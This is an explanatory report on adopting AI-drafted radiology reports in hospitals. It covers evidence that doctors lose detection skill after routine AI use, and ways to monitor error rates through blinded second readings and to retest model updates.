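Doctors who use AI every day may become worse at working without it. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor searches the bowel with a camera for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Ynetnews' *AI use in colonoscopies may erode doctors’ tumor detection skills, study finds* describes a 2025 study of four Polish centres that introduced AI in late 2021. Before that, 19 experienced doctors found an adenoma in 28.4% of 795 colonoscopies. Afterwards, the rate was 22.4% in the 648 colonoscopies they did without AI. HMP Global Learning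 Network's *AI Exposure May Reduce Polyp Detection Skills* gives a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points for the six-point drop.

The drop is unlikely to be due to chance, but the study doesn't prove that AI caused it. The researchers compared different patients in the two periods, who may have differed in ways other than age and sex, which the researchers adjusted for. The ASCO Post's *Routine AI Assistance May Lead to Loss of Skills in Endoscopists* gives a detection rate of 25.3% for colonoscopies with AI in the later period, also below the original 28.4%. Perhaps the doctors had lost skill that the AI only partly replaced, or fewer of the later patients had adenomas. The study lasted only about seven months, all the doctors had done more than 2,000 procedures, and steering a camera through the bowel is different from reading an X-ray. The study therefore can't establish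 whether radiologists would lose skill, or how quickly trainees would.

The study's senior author, Yuichi Mori, also pointed out that if doctors who use AI get worse without it, a trial that compares their work with and without AI will make the AI look too good. A trial of drafts in which each radiologist reports some X-rays unaided would have this problem. The hospital should therefore measure its radiologists' accuracy before introducing drafts, and keep giving them some X-rays without drafts afterwards. Checking their reports on those X-rays would also reveal a loss of skill before a system failure forced everyone to work without drafts.

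### Monitoring and updates

After a model is released, a hospital can't rely on people to report mistakes. At Northwestern, radiologists issued corrections to 16 of the 11,980 reports written before AI drafts were introduced and 17 of those written with them, about 0.1% each. In Aidoc's study, blinded reviewers found important discrepancies in 4.8% of chest X-ray reports written without AI. The hospitals and definitions differ, but the gap is so wide that radiologists probably issue corrections for only a small fraction of errors. For the same reason, Harrison.ai's statement that it has processed more than 16 million studies with no serious incidents reported is weak evidence of safety.

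Regular blinded second readings are much more informative. If radiologists re-read 300 signed reports a month and the true rate of important errors is 5%, they will find 15 on average, but chance alone could produce anything from about 8 to 23. One bad month is therefore weak evidence that the error rate has risen, and a rise from 5% to 7% may take many months to detect. The hospital should decide in advance how many important errors, over what period, will make it stop using drafts.

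Software can help find errors between these checks. The European Society of Radiology's *AI-assisted double reading system able to identify missed findings on chest radiographs* describes a system that compares each signed report with its X-ray. It helped identify confirmed missed findings in about 25 of 25,104 X-rays (0.1%). These were mostly nodules, pneumothoraces and consolidation. A hospital shouldn't use the drafting model for this check, because it would tend to miss the same findings it left out of the draft.

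Recording how much radiologists change the model's drafts is also useful. If they suddenly make fewer changes, the model may have improved or they may have stopped checking. Second readings of the same scans can show which.

An update creates a new model, even if the name stays the same. Suppose the old and new versions each find 380 of 400 pneumothoraces, but the new version misses a different 20. Radiologists who have learned where the old version fails will then watch for the wrong errors. The hospital should therefore compare the versions case by case and review every urgent finding that only the old one caught.

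How much testing to repeat after an update depends on what changed. A new layout may need only a short test with radiologists. New weights, a new base model, a different prompt or a different threshold require rerunning the full set of past cases and doing another silent run. If the drafts have become noticeably different, the hospital should also repeat the reader study. A new scanner can change the results even when the model stays the same, so the hospital should test that scanner's images separately. Each round of testing needs some recent cases the developer has never seen, because a developer who keeps adjusting a model until it passes the same test will eventually fit the model to that test. The hospital should also keep the old version ready to restore.

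Developers release models faster than anyone can test them in this way. Harrison.ai released Harrison.Rad 2 for research use in November 2026, but the drafts that outside radiologists graded came from Harrison.Rad 1.
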